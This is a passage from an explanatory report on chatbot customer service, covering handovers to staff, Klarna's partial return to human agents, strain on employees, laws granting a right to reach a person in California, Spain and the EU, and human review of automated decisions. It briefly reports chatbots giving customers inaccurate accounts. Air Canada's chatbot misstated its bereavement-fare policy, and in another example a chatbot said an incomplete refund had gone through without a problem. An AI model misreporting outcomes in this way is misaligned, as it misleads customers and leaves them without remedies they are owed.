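Commercial products already pass on much of this information. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. None of the three provides evidence that the employee has understood the case. An employee handling three chats at once, as Alibaba's workers did on average, may not have time to read a long transcript. Checking with the customer, for example by asking "You need the wheelchair on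 the 6 p.m. flight, is that right?", takes a few seconds and would expose most misunderstandings.

The employee must also have the authority to fix the problem, not just apologise for it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a customer had paid 653 for a product but got only 598 back. The chatbot replied that the refund had gone through without a problem. The employee who took over found that the customer had not claimed a service fee, and refunded the rest.

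Companies limit what employees can approve to prevent fraud and excessive generosity, but the limits can cost more than they save. If involving a supervisor costs 12, letting employees approve refunds below 12 saves money even if every one is undeserved, at least until customers learn to ask for them. In some places the law may also require companies to give customers access to a person, but this helps little if that person can't change the outcome.

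### Did Klarna bring its staff back?

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced service staff with AI and then changed course. In early 2024 it announced that its chatbot, built with OpenAI, was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time employees (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". He promised customers would always be able to reach a person.

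The reversal was smaller than it sounded. Ivanova reports that the new scheme had just two freelance agents when Siemiatkowski announced it, and that Klarna described itself as "very much still AI-first". The company had also never stopped using human agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* mentions a few thousand who worked for Klarna through outside firms, and says Siemiatkowski hoped the new scheme would eventually replace them. The engineer and writer Gergely Orosz tested the chatbot in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person.

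Customer Experience Dive reported that by November 2025 Klarna was claiming its chatbot did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna's published accounts show that customer service and operations cost $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier. The saving could still be real, because the company was growing and this item covers more than answering customers, but a claimed saving doesn't necessarily mean that spending fell.

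*Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (International Business Times UK, November 2026) still named Klarna, alongside the carmaker Ford, as a company rehiring because AI had disappointed. Klarna's case supports the narrower conclusion that a company that relied heavily on a chatbot came to think it also needed better human service.

### What happens to the employees

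When a chatbot takes the easy cases, employees' work becomes harder even if they handle the same number of customers. Suppose 10 out of 100 customers are angry, and a chatbot handles 60 of the calm ones. Employees receive the other 40, so a quarter of their customers are angry instead of a tenth. An employee who talks to 50 customers a day would face 12 or 13 angry ones instead of 5. The number could be higher, since some customers who began calmly will have lost patience with the chatbot.

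Wang and colleagues warn that employees who only supervise chatbots and take over failed chats may become emotionally exhausted. They may also lose touch with ordinary customer problems, as Bainbridge argued about operators who no longer do the routine work. However, these specialists could watch for trouble and step in sooner. Having employees both supervise chatbots and serve customers directly protects their skills and gives them some relief, but they may be busy with another customer when a chat starts to go wrong.

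The Alibaba experiment can't show how serious the strain would be, because it didn't measure exhaustion and lasted less than three weeks. Workers also saw few of these cases. The type of question the chatbot handled made up only about 6% of all chats, and about 9% of the chatbot's chats were handed over because of frustration, so a worker would have received roughly one such case in every 200 chats. A company that uses a chatbot for most of its customers would expose its staff to far more of them. It should track sick leave, resignations and effort over months.

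Self-checkout attendants in supermarkets do similar work face to face. The machine handles shoppers who have no trouble, and the attendant deals with wine that needs an age check, items that won't scan, and customers whom the machine has wrongly flagged for not paying. If an attendant looks after eight tills, and each needs help for 30 seconds every six minutes, they will get 80 calls an hour and spend two-thirds of their time on them. Nearly every shopper they meet is already waiting for help.

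Attendants have some advantages over chat workers. They can see the problem at a glance and usually clear it with a card or a code, so they rarely have to apologise for something they can't fix. But shops also expect them to prevent theft. A shopper who needs help may feel under suspicion when the attendant looks through the bag, and the attendant has to deal with the resentment. In their experiments on self-service technology, Chen and colleagues studied how customers react to failures, not how a shift of such encounters affects the attendant. Shops could reduce the strain by rotating attendants between self-checkout and staffed tills, where most customers have nothing to complain about, and by fixing the machines that raise the most false alarms.

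## Should customers have a legal right to reach a person?

Customers should probably have a right to reach a person when a problem is urgent or costly, as long as that person can do something about it. A California law creates such a right at large companies from 1 January 2027, and companies in Spain have until 28 December 2026 to comply with a stricter law. The European Union has no general right of this kind, only rules for online financial services and for automated decisions.

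### Three rights that people confuse

Suppose a woman applying for a loan on a bank's website doesn't understand a question on the form, and the chatbot can't explain it. A right to speak to a person would let her ask an employee. If software then turns her down, she needs an employee who will review the decision and can reverse it. And if the software starts refusing nearly everyone by mistake, the bank's staff must be able to overrule it or switch it off.

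A law can provide any one of these without the others. A bank could answer the phone within a minute but employ people who only read out the computer's decision. Another could carefully review every refusal by post but never answer the phone. The power to stop the software belongs to the bank, so customers benefit from it only indirectly.

### California's two laws

California's AB 578 covers only food delivery platforms, such as DoorDash and Uber Eats. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Roche's *California Introduces Consumer Law to Increase Customer Expectations in Food Delivery Services* (2026). The law lets platforms use an automated system for complaints, but if the system can't deal with a customer's concern, the platform must let the customer "promptly connect" with a natural person (California Legislature, *AB-578 Food delivery platforms*, 2025).

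The law doesn't define "promptly" or specify who decides that the automated system has failed. It also requires a full refund if the order never arrives or is the wrong one, unless the customer was responsible or there is evidence of fraud. This makes the right to reach a person more useful, because the employee has fewer grounds to refuse a refund. Contact Center Pipeline, a trade publication, suggests that similar rules could apply to travel cancellations, subscription renewals and insurance claims.

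AB 1609 is much broader and covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Rick Chavez Zbur announced it in January 2026 in *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act*. Its sponsor was a regional branch of the Communications Workers of America, a union that also wants to protect call-centre jobs.

Legislators weakened the bill in stages. In the table, the March version comes from Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), the April version from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), and the final text from GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026).

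| Version | Time to reach a person | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| March | 5 minutes | At most 10 minutes on hold in total |
| April | A good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes | The customer may choose an appointment instead, and the company must estimate the wait |
| As signed in September | A good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day | The company may choose which to offer, and need not estimate the wait |

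After a Senate hearing on 30 June, the Assembly approved the final version 58 to 18, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September. He promised "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots", according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026).

The final change to the appointment rule matters most. Under the April version, a customer in a hurry could insist on waiting for the next free employee. Now the company can offer a call the next day instead, which would be useless to the traveller trying to get her son and his wheelchair onto the next flight. An airline might also argue that the act doesn't apply to it, because federal law bars states from regulating airlines' services.

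The act leaves companies other ways to avoid answering quickly. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and a company meets the good-faith test if it uses commercially reasonable methods designed to comply. The act also excuses companies during computer or telecommunications outages, when customers may need a person most. That exception is reasonable for outages the company couldn't have prevented, but its wording doesn't clearly exclude outages the company caused.

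Only public prosecutors can enforce the act. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the act doesn't specify whether each customer left waiting counts as a separate violation. If each does, 1,000 waiting customers could cost a company nearly $10 million. If a badly staffed phone line counts as a single violation, the first penalty would be at most $5,000, a trivial amount for a company of this size.

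Even so, the law is already influencing the software that companies buy. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers to a person into their AI products. Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, so a company doesn't pay for both the chatbot's failed attempt and the employee.

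### Spain and the European Union

Spain's Law 10/2025 applies to providers of basic services, such as energy, passenger transport and post, and to other large companies. The text in the official gazette (BOE, 2025) requires them to let customers who phone or write electronically request a person from the main menu and at any later point. Customers who are unhappy with the employee can ask for a supervisor during the same call. If that transfer would take three minutes or more, the company may call back the same working day instead. Companies may not cut off a call because the wait has become too long.

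The law took effect in December 2025. Its preamble mentions six months to adapt, but KPMG (2026) and Salvador (2026), in *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*, both say companies have a year.

The main target is for 95% of requests for a person to be answered "on average" in under three minutes. This could mean that 95 out of 100 customers must each wait less than three minutes, or only that the average wait among 95 of them must be under three minutes. If a company answered 60 customers immediately, 35 after seven minutes and the last five after an hour, the average wait among the first 95 would be 35 × 7/95, or about 2.6 minutes. The company would meet the target on the second reading, although 40 customers waited seven minutes or longer. Regulators should use the first reading, which is closer to what customers would expect.

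The EU's rules for financial services sold at a distance, which apply from 19 June 2026, are narrower. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, consumers can ask for a person before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The rules set no maximum waiting time. They come from a directive, so each EU country has to write them into its own law.

A broader right could come from the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law against manipulative design and other unfair practices online. The European Commission scheduled its proposal for late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act gives customers no rights yet.

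### Why companies may offer too little help

The simplest argument for this right is that customers want to talk to a person. The Assembly committee cites a 2024 Ipsos paper in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and only 35% thought chatbots solved their problems effectively. These figures predate the best current chatbots, and people may dislike a service even if it works. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), cites a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than get an AI assistant at once. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of all respondents, would wait 11 minutes or more, so a 15-minute limit is longer than most of them would accept.

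Doctorow (2026) argues in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* that companies generally use AI for work they don't care about doing well. This is too sweeping, since Klarna changed course when it decided its service had become worse. A better explanation is that a company weighs its own losses and may ignore the customer's.

If an employee costs 6 per case and a chatbot error costs the company 40, the company saves money by relying on a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, because its expected loss from errors is only 4 per case. But if each error also costs the customer 200 in missed work or a lost booking, their combined expected loss is 0.10 × 240 = 24 per case, four times the cost of an employee. Competition may correct this if customers can easily go elsewhere, but it does little for someone with only one local water company or a traveller who has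 already paid for her ticket.

A right to reach a person also helps people who can't use the automated system. The preamble to Spain's law notes that digital skills tend to be lower among people who are older or poorer, or who live in small towns. A chatbot that works well for most customers may be useless to someone who can't describe the problem in writing.

The same calculation suggests that customers don't need a person for every question. If a chatbot is wrong about a shop's opening hours 5% of the time, and each error costs the company and the customer 10 together, the expected loss is 0.5 per question, far less than the cost of an employee. California's food delivery law therefore sensibly lets the automated system try first. But the company can keep deciding that the system hasn't failed yet. A fixed trigger, such as two failed attempts, would prevent this. Customers with urgent problems,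 and those who can't use the chatbot, would still need immediate access to a person.

### Cost and rigid deadlines

CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a business coalition, warned of heavy costs, higher prices and possibly worse service. The cost of a deadline depends on the number of requests as well as the time limit. The table applies the Erlang C formula to a company that receives 100 requests an hour to speak to a person. Each request takes six minutes on average, which makes exactly enough work for ten people.

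| Employees | Wait over 3 minutes | Wait over 5 minutes | Wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41% | 30% | 6% |
| 12 | 17% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 6% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 14 | 2% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |

Twelve employees would almost always meet California's 15-minute limit. Spain's target is much shorter, but meeting it on the strict reading would take only 14.

An increase in requests could cost more. The research firm Gartner has warned that rules like these could raise demand for human help by up to 30%. With a 30% increase, the company would have work for 13 people, so its 12 employees would fall further behind every hour. It would need 15 to meet the 15-minute limit as reliably as before. This gives companies a useful incentive to limit the cost by improving their chatbots so that fewer customers ask for a person.

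Reason Foundation, an American free-market think tank, objected that a five-minute limit did not allow for ordinary swings in demand. The criticism is fair if the limit has no exceptions. The option of an appointment deals with this problem, though a law that let the customer choose would be fairer.

Internet Works, a group representing online companies, told the Senate committee that deadlines would push staff to value speed over solving the customer's problem. It also objected that offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger costly duties to all users, including those of free services. The final act weakens this second objection because it excludes free services and applies to large businesses whether or not they use a chatbot. The concern about deadlines remains serious, since staff can answer the next call sooner by hurrying the current customer off the phone.

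Reason Foundation would prefer a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, whether by a person or a machine. That is closer to what customers need, but a company could count a problem as solved when the customer had given up. Regulators could instead combine a limit on waiting times with figures on how many customers return with the same problem.

There is no evidence yet on whether either of the broader laws works, because AB 1609 has not taken effect and Spanish companies are still in their adaptation period. California may not learn much even after AB 1609 takes effect. The signed law doesn't require companies to record response times, a gap Reason Foundation pointed out in the bill in March, so a prosecutor may have to rely on complaints. Spain, by contrast, requires companies to prove that they comply and to have their service measurements audited every year.

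### When the person can't help

AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support, but it doesn't require that this person be able to change anything. A company could comply with staff who only apologise and repeat what the chatbot said. Spain's requirements for training and access to a supervisor reduce this risk, but they don't guarantee that the supervisor can approve a refund.

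Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada shows why getting a remedy can matter more than reaching a person. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days after the ticket was issued, but it linked to the actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied afterwards and was refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still didn't pay the refund.

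In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The $880 in some accounts is the refund Moffatt had asked for.)

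Moffatt won without any right to reach a person, because ordinary law already made the airline responsible for misleading its customers. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and few people will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. Customers need both liability and access to a person, because liability compensates them after a loss that an employee with the right information could have prevented.

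### Having a person review a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

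Most chatbot failures fall outside this article. A chatbot that keeps offering the wrong menu hasn't made a decision with legal effects, and a refused €20 refund is probably not significant enough to qualify.

The word "solely" could also make the right easy to avoid, since a company can have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made one way of avoiding it harder. A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny having made a decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

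In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had deactivated drivers its software suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. A review therefore counts only if an employee properly considers the case.

A newer EU directive on consumer credit goes further, giving borrowers the right to an explanation and a human review whenever the credit check involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee also took part. Its rules are due to apply from 20 November 2026.

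### Does human review change outcomes?

Appeals to American health insurers suggest that a second look can change many decisions. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered, or about 10% of all refusals. Software didn't make all the original decisions. People also probably appealed the cases they were most likely to win, so the reversal rate would be lower if everyone appealed. But many people who could benefit from a right to a review clearly don't use it when they have to request the review themselves.

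Reviewers are less reliable when they mainly see the software's recommendation. Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. He also warned that a nominal human check can make a faulty system look acceptable.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova describe a more encouraging case in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania used software that scored the risk to each child, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other information.

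Reviewers need the original evidence, enough time and the authority to disagree. A company could check whether its reviewers are effective by mixing old cases with known errors into their work and counting how many errors they catch. The share of decisions they reverse is a poor measure by itself, because it can be low either when the software is accurate or when the reviewers are careless.

### Being able to stop the system

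Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the people who run a system. Providers of high-risk AI must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

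These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Driverless cars mostly remain under vehicle-approval law instead.

An ordinary customer service chatbot isn't high-risk under the act, so Article 14 wouldn't have required Air Canada to have a stop button for its chatbot. A company would still be wise to have one. If an employee learns that a chatbot is describing a refund policy that doesn't exist, correcting one customer's case won't stop it from misleading the next customer, and the employee may have no power to switch it off.

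For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A second check on the remote worker's "No" in Austin would have worked the same way.
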